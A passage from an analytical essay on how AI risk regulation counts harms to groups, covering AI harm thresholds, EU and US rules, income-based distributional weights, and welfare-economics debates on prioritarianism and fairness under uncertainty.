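| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
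| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic, cost-effective mitigation, five stayed above 10%, among them inequality and unemployment at 11%. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise beliefs and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. The mean severities of the top five risks are also too close together to rank those risks with much confidence.

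The severity scale measures total harm. The study treats distribution as a risk in its own right, since inequality is one of the 24 rows and the description of power centralisation includes an unfair distribution of benefits. But an expert rating cyberattacks or false information has no separate place to record that the harm falls mainly on people who are already badly off.

Unlike the company thresholds, the study covers who is vulnerable. Experts rated seven types of actor and 14 industries. They rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk they considered, and companies that supply computing infrastructure among the least vulnerable. They put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. The actor types are based on people's roles in the AI economy. Affected stakeholders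 include members of the public, consumers and employees subject to AI decisions, so a surgeon and an unemployed cleaner can both be in that category.

The scale also shows how uncertain the exchange between lives and money is. If the two limbs of each definition describe equally serious events, dividing the money by the number of people gives an implied price per victim:

| Definition | People | Money | Implied price per person |
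|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | roughly $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic harm | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The highest of these prices is about a thousand times the lowest. Anyone who uses such a definition as a single scale of severity relies on a price like these, even though its drafters may never have intended its parts to be equivalent. Saeri and colleagues say that the parts of theirs might not be.

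### European duties to identify affected people

Legal scholars have criticised this whole approach. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that risk regulation handles hard-to-quantify harms badly and overlooks some of the people AI harms, typically members of marginalised groups. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, goes further, arguing that the concept of risk itself reproduces dominant ideas about whose interests matter. Fry also cites the view that every risk-based regulator has to decide who is at risk. Parts of the European Union's AI Act make that decision explicitly.

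Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. As Fry summarises it, the provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and estimates how likely they are, in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 9 also requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. High-risk uses include decisions about employment, education, essential services, migration and law enforcement.

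Article 27 also requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. It applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must list the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect, the specific harms those groups could suffer, and what they will do if those harms occur. A bank using a credit-scoring system would have to consider groups such as recent migrants with short credit histories. The article does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

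None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to delaying them until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*. The earlier date is for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Since February 2025, a group-based rule in the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, where this distorts someone's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The rule has no minimum number of victims, so it could apply to a chatbot that manipulated one destitute person into a ruinous loan.

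The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and imposes extra duties on those with systemic risk. It defines these by their high-impact capabilities and their significant effect on the EU market, either because of their reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Officials can also consider the number of business customers and registered users. These measures of scale don't distinguish between kinds of user, but the mention of fundamental rights gives groups a place in the definition that they don't have in SB 53.

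Gardhouse and colleagues examine how the Act deals with AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. They find it lacking on equity, both in how fairly the benefits of agents are spread and in how fairly agents make decisions. This is partly because agents aren't necessarily high-risk systems under the Act. A general office agent that decides which customers get a quick reply may treat some groups worse without any provider or user having a duty to assess the effects on those groups.

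### Voluntary guidance and local audits in the United States

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to map a system's impacts on individuals, communities and society, according to Ziosi and colleagues. They describe similar advice from professional bodies, such as a standard from the engineering association IEEE that lists the people a self-driving car might affect, from pedestrians and taxi unions to disability advocates. But Ziosi and colleagues find that such guidance does not specify which dimensions to assess, and that methods for involving the affected people remain limited or little used.

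A list of affected people does not show how harm is distributed among them. An organisation can identify pedestrians as stakeholders without estimating their probability of injury or comparing it with passengers'.

New York City requires a comparison between groups. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, and the employer must publish a summary.

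Suppose 400 men apply and the tool selects 200, while 100 women apply and it selects 35. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. At the men's rate, 15 more women would have been selected. With 100 times as many applicants and selections, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the difference would be 1,500 women. An impact ratio therefore leaves out the amount of harm, which a total-harm measure includes. It also leaves out how badly each rejected applicant needed the job.

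Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a group's selection rate as a sign of discrimination if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The New York law sets no minimum ratio. An employer who publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied with the audit requirement, though the result may help someone who sues under a discrimination law.

The federal side of that threat has weakened. Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, even unintentionally. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to abandon the doctrine as far as the law allows. The agency that enforces employment discrimination law told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September, and in December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its civil rights rules for organisations that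 receive federal money. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended deleting references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the NIST framework.

These changes left in place the employment statute, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact. Workers can still sue, and cities and states can enforce their own laws. But a group comparison is less likely to lead to federal action than it was in 2024, so employers have less reason to make one voluntarily.

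As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, though bills have been proposed. Dougherty reports that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to adopt similar legislation.

### Groups for uses, totals for models

Among these texts, rules for particular uses of AI mostly require attention to groups, while rules for frontier models mostly set thresholds for total harm. In *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, the law firm Fisher Phillips draws a similar contrast between the RAISE Act, which focuses on catastrophe, and most other state AI laws and bills, which focus on matters such as bias and discrimination.

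One partial explanation is that the affected groups are easier to identify once the use is known. A company that sells a hiring tool knows it will affect job applicants and can compare their results, while the developer of a general-purpose model may have hundreds of millions of users doing unrelated things. But many developers know which languages their users write in and which countries they live in, and they could compare error rates across these groups without knowing every use.

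The EU's definition of systemic risk is a partial exception because it includes fundamental rights. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI is a clearer exception because it covers general-purpose models and lists harmful bias alongside help with chemical and biological weapons, though it too is voluntary.

Incident reporting is another exception, since it can begin with a single victim. SB 53's critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a developer's loss of control of a model, if either causes death or bodily injury. Neither requires 50 victims. The RAISE Act has matching provisions. In the EU, a developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report serious incidents, which include the death of one person or serious harm to one person's health.

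A law can require developers to report a single death without requiring them to record who died. California's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer may mention the victims in the description, but the law doesn't require their number, income, age or group. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on these incidents, which must be "anonymized and aggregated" according to AGORA's copy of the law. New York's first such report is due in 2028, under the same condition. Removing names protects the victims' privacy and would still allow a breakdown by group, but the aggregation requirement lets officials decide whether to publish one.

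## Giving extra weight to losses of the worse off

Even when we know who suffered a harm, we still have to decide how much each loss should count. In the earlier benefit example, a wrong decision could lower one person's well-being from 100 to 80 or another's from 30 to 10. Many people would call the second mistake worse. Welfare economists have several formulas that express this judgement. They are easiest to explain without uncertainty, when each option leads to one known list of well-being levels.

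### The Pigou–Dalton principle and concave functions

The two people end up at 80 and 30 if the mistake hits the first, and at 100 and 10 if it hits the second. Both pairs add up to 110, but the first is better under the Pigou–Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Under this principle, transferring well-being from one person to someone worse off is an improvement, as long as it narrows the gap between them and affects nobody else. Going from 100 and 10 to 80 and 30 is such a transfer, of 20 points. It leaves the plain sum unchanged, so the sum satisfies only a weak version of the principle, which requires that such transfers never count as making things worse.

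A rule can satisfy the strict version by transforming each person's level before adding. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, call a rule prioritarian if it ranks outcomes by

W = g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ),

where uᵢ is person i's well-being and g is strictly increasing and concave. Because g is increasing, more well-being for anyone always raises W. Because it is concave, each further point for the same person adds less than the one before. The square root has both properties. The roots of 80 and 30 add up to 14.4, and those of 100 and 10 to 13.2.

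A loss of 9 points counts about 2.2 times as much for someone at 25 as for someone at 100. The worse-off person's square root drops from 5 to 4, a fall of 1, while the better-off person's drops from 10 to 9.54, a fall of 0.46. The ratio grows with the size of the loss, from close to 2 for a tiny loss to 3.7 if each person loses 25 points.

Sums of square roots are hard to interpret, but Bovens's rule converts them into a level of well-being by squaring the average root. Economists call this level the equally distributed equivalent, because everyone having it would be as good as the actual distribution. For any other g, it is the inverse of g applied to the average value of g across all persons. For 99 people at 100 and one at 0, the average square root is (99 × 10 + 0) / 100 = 9.9, and its square is 98.01. The mean is 99, so someone who accepts the square root would give up to 0.99 points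 of average well-being to make everyone equal.

If all 100 people had instead lost one point each, everyone would be at 99, and so would the equivalent. Total harm is 100 in both cases, but the equivalent falls from full well-being by 1.99 points per person when the loss is concentrated and by 1 when it is spread evenly, so concentration almost doubles the drop. When outcomes are uncertain, an evaluator can apply g either to people's expected well-being or to the levels they end up with, and the two methods can give different results.

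### How much priority

The square root belongs to a family of functions that the economist Anthony Atkinson made standard in the measurement of inequality:

g(u) = u^(1−γ) / (1−γ) if γ is not 1, and g(u) = ln u if γ = 1.

The parameter γ measures aversion to inequality. At γ = 0 the rule is the plain sum, and at γ = 0.5 it gives the same rankings as the square root. A very small loss to a person at level u gets a weight proportional to u^(−γ), so the weight for someone at 25 is 4^γ times the weight for someone at 100. The last two columns of the table give the equally distributed equivalent when 99 people are at 100 and one is at 25 or at 1.

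| γ | Weight at 25 relative to 100 | Equivalent, one person at 25 | Equivalent, one person at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.25 | 99.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 99.00 | 98.21 |
| 1 | 4 | 98.62 | 95.50 |
| 2 | 16 | 97.09 | 50.25 |

At γ = 2, one person close to 0 cuts the group's equivalent in half. If that person is at exactly 0, the equivalent is 0 for any γ of 1 or more, however well off the other 99 are. If death is scored as 0, these values of γ are useless for comparing outcomes in which someone dies.

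The zero point also affects how much extra weight the worse off get. Adding 100 to everyone's score doesn't change the gaps between people or, for a fixed population, how the plain sum ranks outcomes. But it moves the two people at 100 and 25 to 200 and 125, and with γ = 1 the ratio of their weights drops from 4 to 1.6. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that prioritarian rules make stronger assumptions about the measurement of well-being than utilitarianism does.

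As γ grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin, which compares the worst-off person in each outcome, then the second worst-off if they are tied, and so on. Leximin ranks an outcome with 100 people at level 1 above an outcome with 99 people at level 100 and one at level 0, which is hard to accept.

Another kind of rule gives each rank a fixed weight, with the largest weight for the lowest rank. Suppose two people are at levels 50 and 90, and the lower rank has a weight of 2 and the higher a weight of 1. A loss to the person at 50 then counts double. If the other person falls from 90 to 40, the weight on the person at 50 drops to 1, although that person's life hasn't changed. This can't happen in a prioritarian sum, where each person's weight depends only on their own level.

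### Priority is different from equality

The philosopher Derek Parfit emphasized that independence in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), which begins with an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. Moving to a suburb would benefit the first child more than moving to a city, where special treatment is available, would benefit the second. Nagel thinks helping the second child is still more urgent. An egalitarian can explain this by the gap between the children. On what Parfit calls the Priority View, the gap is irrelevant, and helping the second child would be just as urgent if there were no sibling. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

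In Derek Parfit's Divided World example, the two halves of humanity don't know of each other's existence. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. Someone may prefer the second situation even though average well-being is 10 points lower. Since neither half knows the other exists, the reason can't be envy or domination. To justify the preference, an egalitarian has to hold that the inequality is bad in itself. A prioritarian can hold that a gain of 40 points for people at 100 matters more than a loss of 60 points for people at 200.

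Whether the losses of the worse off matter enough to make 140 for everyone better than the unequal world depends on γ. The equally distributed equivalent of the unequal world is 145.7 at γ = 0.5, 141.4 at γ = 1 and 133.3 at γ = 2. An Atkinson prioritarian therefore prefers 140 for everyone only if γ is above about 1.17, and one who uses the square root (γ = 0.5) prefers the unequal world.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends prioritarianism by appealing to fairness. He argues that people affected by a choice have competing claims on it, and that when two of them stand to lose the same amount, the worse-off person has the stronger claim.

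Parfit's main argument against valuing equality in itself is the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, however it happens. On this view, if some people are blind, blinding the sighted would make things better in one way, though it would help nobody. Prioritarianism does not imply this, because g is increasing, so any loss without a gain lowers W.

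Most egalitarians care about well-being too, and many say that the harm of levelling down always outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) thinks this reply doesn't go far enough, because a theory can be implausible in what it counts as a reason even if its overall verdicts are acceptable. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. He challenges its underlying assumption that nothing can be bad in any way unless it is bad for someone. He suggests that it would be bad if mass murderers fared better than saints, even if this were worse for nobody. Parfit grants that people who believe in retribution must give up the assumption, but he doesn't believe in retribution.

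The dispute affects which number to report. Atkinson's index of inequality is 1 minus the ratio of the equally distributed equivalent to the mean. For two people at 100 and 25, with the square root, the equivalent is 56.25 and the mean is 62.5, so the index is 0.1. If the first person falls to 25, the index falls to 0, its best value, while the equivalent drops to 25. Judging systems by the index alone would therefore reward levelling down, and training classifiers to have equal error rates can do the same.

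Parfit leaves open whether being worse off depends on a person's life as a whole, their situation at the time, or the urgency of a particular need. He compares treatment for a painful illness that sometimes afflicts the rich with seaside holidays for the poor. Priority for urgent needs favours the treatment, while priority for people whose lives are worse overall favours the holidays. The benefits example is ambiguous in the same way, because a well-being level of 30 could describe a bad month or a whole life that goes badly.

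### The utilitarian reply

Utilitarians can explain much of this without a concave g. An extra $1,000 does more good for a poor household than for a rich one, so a plain sum of well-being already gives more weight to money lost by the poor. This alone explains why emptying the bank accounts of a million people with $600 each is worse than taking the same total from large companies.

The reply is strongest when losses are measured in money. Parfit, however, defines his units so that a rise from 9 to 10 benefits a person exactly as much as a rise from 99 to 100. His units therefore already reflect the full effect of diminishing returns to money before anyone applies g. He also claims that well-being itself has "diminishing marginal moral importance".

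The discounts on additional income and additional well-being compound. If well-being is the square root of income, a small sum adds twice as much to the well-being of a person with a quarter of another's income. Taking the square root of well-being as well, to give extra weight to the worse off, raises the ratio to 2.8.

Parfit adds that diminishing returns to money have exceptions. Someone whose disability is expensive to manage might benefit less from an extra $1,000 than a healthy person who is better off. The plain sum is then higher if the healthy person gets the money, but a prioritarian sum may not be.

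People still disagree about whether a fall from 25 to 16 is worse than a fall from 100 to 91, even if both are accepted as equal losses of well-being. Intuition is unreliable here because it is difficult to imagine a person at 25 without also imagining that the loss hurts them more. An evaluator can also accidentally count the same concern twice if the people who set the well-being scale had already made losses near the bottom larger because they seemed more important. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) insists on separating the two reasons for weighting, and recommends weights for the diminishing value of income but not for the distribution of well-being.

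### Income weights in the United States and Britain

The weights that governments have adopted are of the utilitarian kind. In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. As *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) notes, the revision gave agencies the option of weighting costs and benefits by income. The weight for a group was

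(median income of the group / national median income)^(−1.4).

The number 1.4 is an elasticity: when income rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.4%.

The option lasted a little over a year. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on deregulation that directed the Office to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version, which has no such weights (Federal Register, 2025). Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the draft, also dates the withdrawal to January 2025. The weights still have supporters, and a report published in November by Equitable Growth (2025) argues that many federal agencies and non-profit organisations could feasibly calculate them.

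Britain still uses these weights. The current edition of the government's appraisal manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), has the same formula with an exponent of 1.3. Analysts first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, and they must show weighted results next to unweighted ones. The next table gives the weights for several elasticities. The highest, 1.6, is the estimate from Acland and Greenberg's meta-analysis, *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*.

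| Group's median income | 1.0 | 1.3 (UK) | 1.4 (US, 2023) | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of national median | 3.00 | 4.17 | 4.66 | 5.80 |
| Half | 2.00 | 2.46 | 2.64 | 3.03 |
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Four times | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Many economists dislike such weights even if they favour redistribution. If benefits to households at a third of the median are weighted by 4.66, a regulation could pass the test while costing median households $4 for every $1 of benefit to the poorer households. Giving the poorer households the $4 in cash would help them more. That is a good argument where the government would actually make the transfer, but where it wouldn't, the choice is between the regulation and nothing.

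To apply weights, analysts also need to know who ends up with a benefit. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines how benefits in one market pass through to others. For example, if a new railway line pushes up rents along its route, some of the gain goes to landlords, and the tenants' weight is the wrong one for that share.

### The value of preventing a death

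American cost-benefit analysis values a small reduction in someone's risk of dying at what that person would pay for it. A person willing to pay $500 to lower the risk by 1 in 10,000 has a "value per statistical life" of $500 × 10,000 = $5 million. Someone richer might pay $2,000 for the same reduction, which gives a value of $20 million.

Adler and colleagues write this value as a fraction. The numerator is u − v, the person's well-being if they survive minus their well-being if they die. v can be above zero because people care about what they leave to their heirs. The denominator is the expected gain in the person's well-being from an extra dollar. The fraction tends to be larger for rich people because they have more to lose by dying, which raises the numerator, and an extra dollar adds less to their well-being, which lowers the denominator.

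A utilitarian drops the denominator and counts only u − v. A prioritarian who looks at how people end up counts g(u) − g(v). Suppose survival would leave A at 100 and B at 25, and death would leave each with half as much.

| Rule | Value of saving A divided by value of saving B |
|---|---|
| Plain sum, γ = 0 | 4 |
| γ = 0.5 | 2 |
| γ = 1 | 1 |
| γ = 2 | 1/4 |

Adler and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, willingness to pay and the plain sum of well-being always put a higher value on reducing the wealthier person's risk. The prioritarian value can rise, fall or stay the same as wealth increases, depending on the functions used. If A's well-being is 100, B's is 25, and death puts both at 0, the square root gives 10 for saving A and 5 for saving B. A prioritarian using the square root therefore still favours A, because A's death destroys four times as much well-being.

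Agencies rarely let the monetary value of a life vary with wealth. According to Adler and colleagues, public resistance is so strong that officials rejected a higher value for airline passengers, who are richer than average, even though the passengers would also have borne the costs. The final version of the 2023 circular treated a uniform value as already weighted for income, so agencies were not to weight it again. The reasoning was that poorer people would pay less for safety and that the weights would exactly cancel this difference. They do so only if willingness to pay for safety has an income elasticity of 1.4, the same elasticity used in the weights, but most estimates from wage data are below 1.

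### Is the weight arbitrary?

Parfit concedes that the Priority View doesn't determine how much priority the worse off should get, and that people must use their judgement. Critics see this as a serious weakness in a public formula. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Distributional Weights Should Be Dropped from the Draft Circular A-4* objects that weights give a false impression of scientific precision and hide a value judgement in the numbers.

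Leaving out the weights still involves a value judgement. Adler and colleagues point out that, for small changes, an unweighted sum of willingness to pay is equivalent to a sum of changes in well-being, each weighted in inverse proportion to the value of a dollar to that person. If a dollar does a rich person a quarter as much good as a poor person, counting their dollars equally gives a unit of the rich person's well-being four times the weight of a unit of the poor person's.

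There is at least some evidence on the value of income, but the estimates differ. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 for the elasticity. In February 2026 the Treasury assumed 1.0 when it discounted future benefits and 1.3 when it weighted incomes. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, concludes that every estimation method needs strong assumptions, because there is no objective way to compare well-being between people, and that analysts have to choose weights by judgement.

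Because γ expresses a moral view, it cannot be inferred from how people spend their money, but people can be asked about choices that depend on it. Suppose a policy takes one point of well-being from someone at 100 to give to someone at 25, and some of it is lost on the way. How much must arrive for the policy to be worthwhile? An answer of about half a point implies a γ of 0.5, a quarter implies 1, and a sixteenth implies 2. Parfit's Divided World can serve as a second question, since preferring 140 for everyone implies a γ above 1.17. If someone's two answers imply very different values, they may be thinking of money instead of well-being, or their view may not fit Atkinson's formula.

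Some outcomes can be ranked without choosing a value for γ. The outcome 80 and 30 is better than 100 and 10 for every γ above zero, because the totals are equal and a Pigou–Dalton transfer turns 100 and 10 into 80 and 30. The size of γ matters when the option with less total harm is worse for people who are already badly off. For such cases, HM Treasury's manual recommends varying the uncertain assumptions and reporting the switching value, which is the value at which the preferred option stops being worth choosing.

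The same technique works for γ. Suppose there is money for only one of two safeguards. The first would prevent a fall from 100 to 80 and the second a fall from 30 to 20, for the same number of people. The first ranks higher under the plain sum, by 20 points to 10, and under the square root, but only by 1.06 to 1.01. The ranking reverses at a γ of about 0.54, so people who disagree about the exact weight can still agree on the second safeguard if they all put γ at 1 or higher.

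## Fair chances or fair outcomes

When results are uncertain, someone who gives extra weight to the worse off has to decide whether to apply it to each person's prospects beforehand or to how people would end up in each state of the world. The economist Peter Diamond published the standard example of the difference in 1967. In Fleurbaey's version, Ann and Bob both want a prize worth 4 points of well-being, but only one can have it. An official can give it to Ann or toss a fair coin.

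| | Prize to Ann, heads | Prize to Ann, tails | Coin toss, heads | Coin toss, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Diamond argued that the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. But whichever way the coin lands, one person has 4 and the other has 0, just as when the official picks Ann. The total is 4 in every column, so no risk measure applied to the total can distinguish the two policies. Applying a concave function to each column doesn't help either, since an impartial evaluator considers 4 and 0 just as good as 0 and 4.

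Diamond's judgement depends on Ann and Bob having equal claims to the prize. Bovens describes three applicants competing for two places. A reliable test is certain to exclude the weakest applicant, while a test that leaves much to chance gives all three a similar risk of rejection. Bovens thinks the reliable test is clearly the right one to use, even though it makes their chances less equal.

### Harsanyi's theorem

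In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi had published an argument that implies a tie between the two policies. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) still describes it as the seminal work on combining people's preferences under risk. As Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, state the theorem, it rests on two assumptions:

- Every individual, and also the observer who judges on society's behalf, ranks prospects by expected utility.
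- Whenever all individuals prefer one prospect to another, so does the observer. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

It follows that the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

A short calculation shows why. Let V be the observer's utility for a distribution of well-being, and suppose a prospect leads to distribution u with probability p and to distribution v otherwise. Everyone's expected well-being is the same as if they got the averaged distribution pu + (1 − p)v for certain. An observer who respects people's expectations must therefore treat the two as equally good, so

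V(pu + (1 − p)v) = pV(u) + (1 − p)V(v).

Only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies this for all u, v and p. If the observer is also impartial, the weights are equal.

Suppose the official could divide Diamond's prize so that Ann and Bob each got 2 for certain. The coin toss also gives each of them an expected 2, so V(2, 2) must equal the average of V(4, 0) and V(0, 4). Anonymity makes those two values equal, so V(2, 2) = V(4, 0), and the observer cannot prefer the equal distribution.

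Harsanyi saw the theorem as support for utilitarianism. In *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) note that many others read it as a negative result, because an observer who wants to give more priority to the worst off has to drop one of its assumptions. Ex ante egalitarians drop expected utility for society, while ex post egalitarians keep it but stop deferring to people's expectations.

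The well-being scale in the following examples already accounts for people's attitudes to risk. Fleurbaey assumes that expected well-being correctly measures each person's interests before the outcome is known, so an even chance of 0 or 4 is as good for Bob as getting 2 for certain.

### Equalising expectations

An ex ante egalitarian calculates each person's expected well-being and applies an inequality-averse rule to those expectations. If Ann gets the prize outright, the expectations are 4 and 0. With square roots, their equally distributed equivalent is ((2 + 0) / 2)² = 1. The toss gives expectations of 2 and 2, and an equivalent of 2, so it ranks higher, as Diamond wanted. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal defended a version of this view in 1992.

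The toss also gets the same value as dividing the prize equally, although the toss is certain to leave one person with nothing. Fleurbaey uses a climate change example to show how serious this problem can be. In one scenario the extreme latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. In both, the final distribution is much worse than it would be without climate change.

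Suppose everyone would have a well-being of 50 without climate change. With it, half of humanity will be at 90 and half at 10, and each half is equally likely to be the better-off one. The equally distributed equivalent is 40 whichever half is better off, so the evaluator already knows that the outcome will be worse than everyone being at 50. But each person's expected well-being is still 50, so an ex ante egalitarian has to call climate change harmless. If the better-off half reached 92 instead of 90, they would have to call it an improvement, although the equally distributed equivalent would still be below 41.

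This judgement violates dominance, the principle that a prospect with a worse result in every state cannot be better. Fleurbaey defends the principle by imagining an omniscient adviser who ranks final results as the evaluator does. The adviser would recommend avoiding climate change in every scenario. The evaluator can work this out without asking, and so has no reason to do anything else. Fleurbaey and Zuber attribute the violation to combining fairness with respect for expectations, since everyone can favour a policy that increases inequality if they all have a reasonable chance of winning.

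Another objection is that once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, the expectations are 4 and 0 again. An ex ante egalitarian who recalculates at this point will want another toss, and then another, so nobody ever gets the prize. Epstein and Segal reply that the evaluation can take the past into account. If the evaluator calculates expectations only at the relevant time, before the first toss, Bob has had his fair chance and there is no need to toss again.

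Fleurbaey and colleagues accept that this reply removes the inconsistency over time, but they consider the violation of dominance more serious, and the reply doesn't address it. Someone also has to decide when to compare people's expectations, which is harder when there is no coin toss. Before a company trains a medical chatbot, expectations are equal because the chatbot might turn out to serve speakers of any language badly. After training, it may be certain that the problem affects speakers of one particular language, so expectations are no longer equal.

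### Averaging a prioritarian sum

An ex post egalitarian evaluates the distribution in each state and then averages over the states. In the simplest version, the evaluator calculates the expected value of the prioritarian sum g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ). Adler and Sanchirico defended the ex post approach in 2006. It handles the climate case well, because the sum of square roots is lower with climate change in both scenarios.

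One problem with the additive version is that it penalizes risks that everyone shares. Suppose one option leaves either everyone at 100 or everyone at 0, with equal probability, and the other guarantees everyone 49. The gamble gives each person a higher expected well-being, 50 rather than 49, and nobody can end up worse off than anyone else. But the expected square root is 5 for the gamble and 7 for the guaranteed 49, so the additive rule ranks the gamble lower. It would rank the gamble below any guaranteed level above 25.

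Fleurbaey calls this paternalism that a concern about inequality cannot justify, because there is no inequality in either state. Bovens is more tolerant and lists reducing the risk to individuals as one concern a policy analyst may have, alongside avoiding catastrophes and reducing inequality in outcomes or expectations. An analyst with this concern would not accept a risk on other people's behalf even if they would accept it themselves. That is a possible view about risk, but it isn't a view about distribution, because it would apply equally to a population of one.

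### Fleurbaey's theorem

Fleurbaey looks for a rule that avoids both failures, and requires three things of it:

- Dominance: if one prospect's result is at least as good as another's in every state, the prospect is at least as good.
- Pareto for equal risk: if everyone has the same well-being as everyone else in every state of both prospects, and each person expects more from the first, the first is better.
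- Pareto for no risk: if neither prospect involves any uncertainty and everyone is better off in the first, the first is better.

Together these almost determine how to handle uncertainty. The proof replaces a complicated prospect with a simple one in three steps:

1. In each state s, find the equally distributed equivalent e(uˢ) of the actual distribution uˢ. Pareto for no risk guarantees that there is exactly one candidate for this level.
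2. Replace everyone's well-being in each state with that level. Since the result is as good as before in every state, dominance makes the new prospect as good as the old one.
3. In the new prospect everyone shares the same risk, so by Pareto for equal risk, its ranking depends on each person's expected level.

If state s has probability pₛ, the value of the original prospect is therefore

p₁e(u¹) + … + pₘe(uᵐ),

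which Fleurbaey calls the expected equally distributed equivalent. (The full proof uses small margins, because Fleurbaey doesn't initially assume that the ranking is continuous.) For a prioritarian, the last step in finding e converts the average of g back into a level of well-being. The additive rule skips this step, and that is why it treats shared risks too cautiously.

With square roots, the shared gamble between 100 and 0 now has a value of 50 and ranks above the certain 49. Climate change has a value of 40 and ranks below 50. The theorem shows how to combine a concern about inequality with uncertainty. It doesn't prove that inequality matters, because a utilitarian can also accept all three requirements by using the plain average as the equivalent.

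Diamond's case still ends in a tie, since the equivalent is 1 whether Ann is given the prize or a toss decides who gets it. Fleurbaey deals with this by assuming that the well-being numbers already contain everything relevant, including whether someone had a fair chance. The philosopher John Broome had argued in 1984 that fairness can be included in this way. If having had a fair chance were worth 1 point to the loser, the toss would leave the winner with 4 and the loser with 1 whoever won, and the equivalent would rise from 1 to 2.25. But the theorem doesn't determine how many points a fair chance is worth to the loser, so someone has to decide.

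The rule respects people's expectations when everyone shares the same risk, but it can override them otherwise. Ann and Bob each expect 2 whether they toss a coin for the prize or divide it, yet the rule prefers the division. Fleurbaey argues that they are indifferent only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they did, the loser would want the division and the winner would want the toss. The evaluator doesn't know who will lose either, but does know that the toss will leave someone with 0, and can give priority to what that person would want if informed. Fleurbaey acknowledges that describing this as ignorance fits less well if the world is indeterministic, because there is then no fact yet about who will lose.

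A similar conflict arises in Fleurbaey's insurance example, where people with a low risk of illness are poorer than people with a high risk, and the government considers making everyone buy full cover at the same price. This would lower the expected well-being of the low-risk group, who would subsidise the others. An ex ante egalitarian rejects the scheme because that group already has lower expected well-being. But the low-risk people who fall ill would be the worst off without the scheme, and they gain from it, so a sufficiently inequality-averse ex post evaluator approves.

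### Why unaffected people change the result

The price of Fleurbaey's rule is that nobody can evaluate one group's risks without knowing how everyone else is doing. Suppose Ann can have 36 for certain or toss a coin for 100 or 0, while Bob's level stays the same whatever she does. With square roots, the expected equivalents are:

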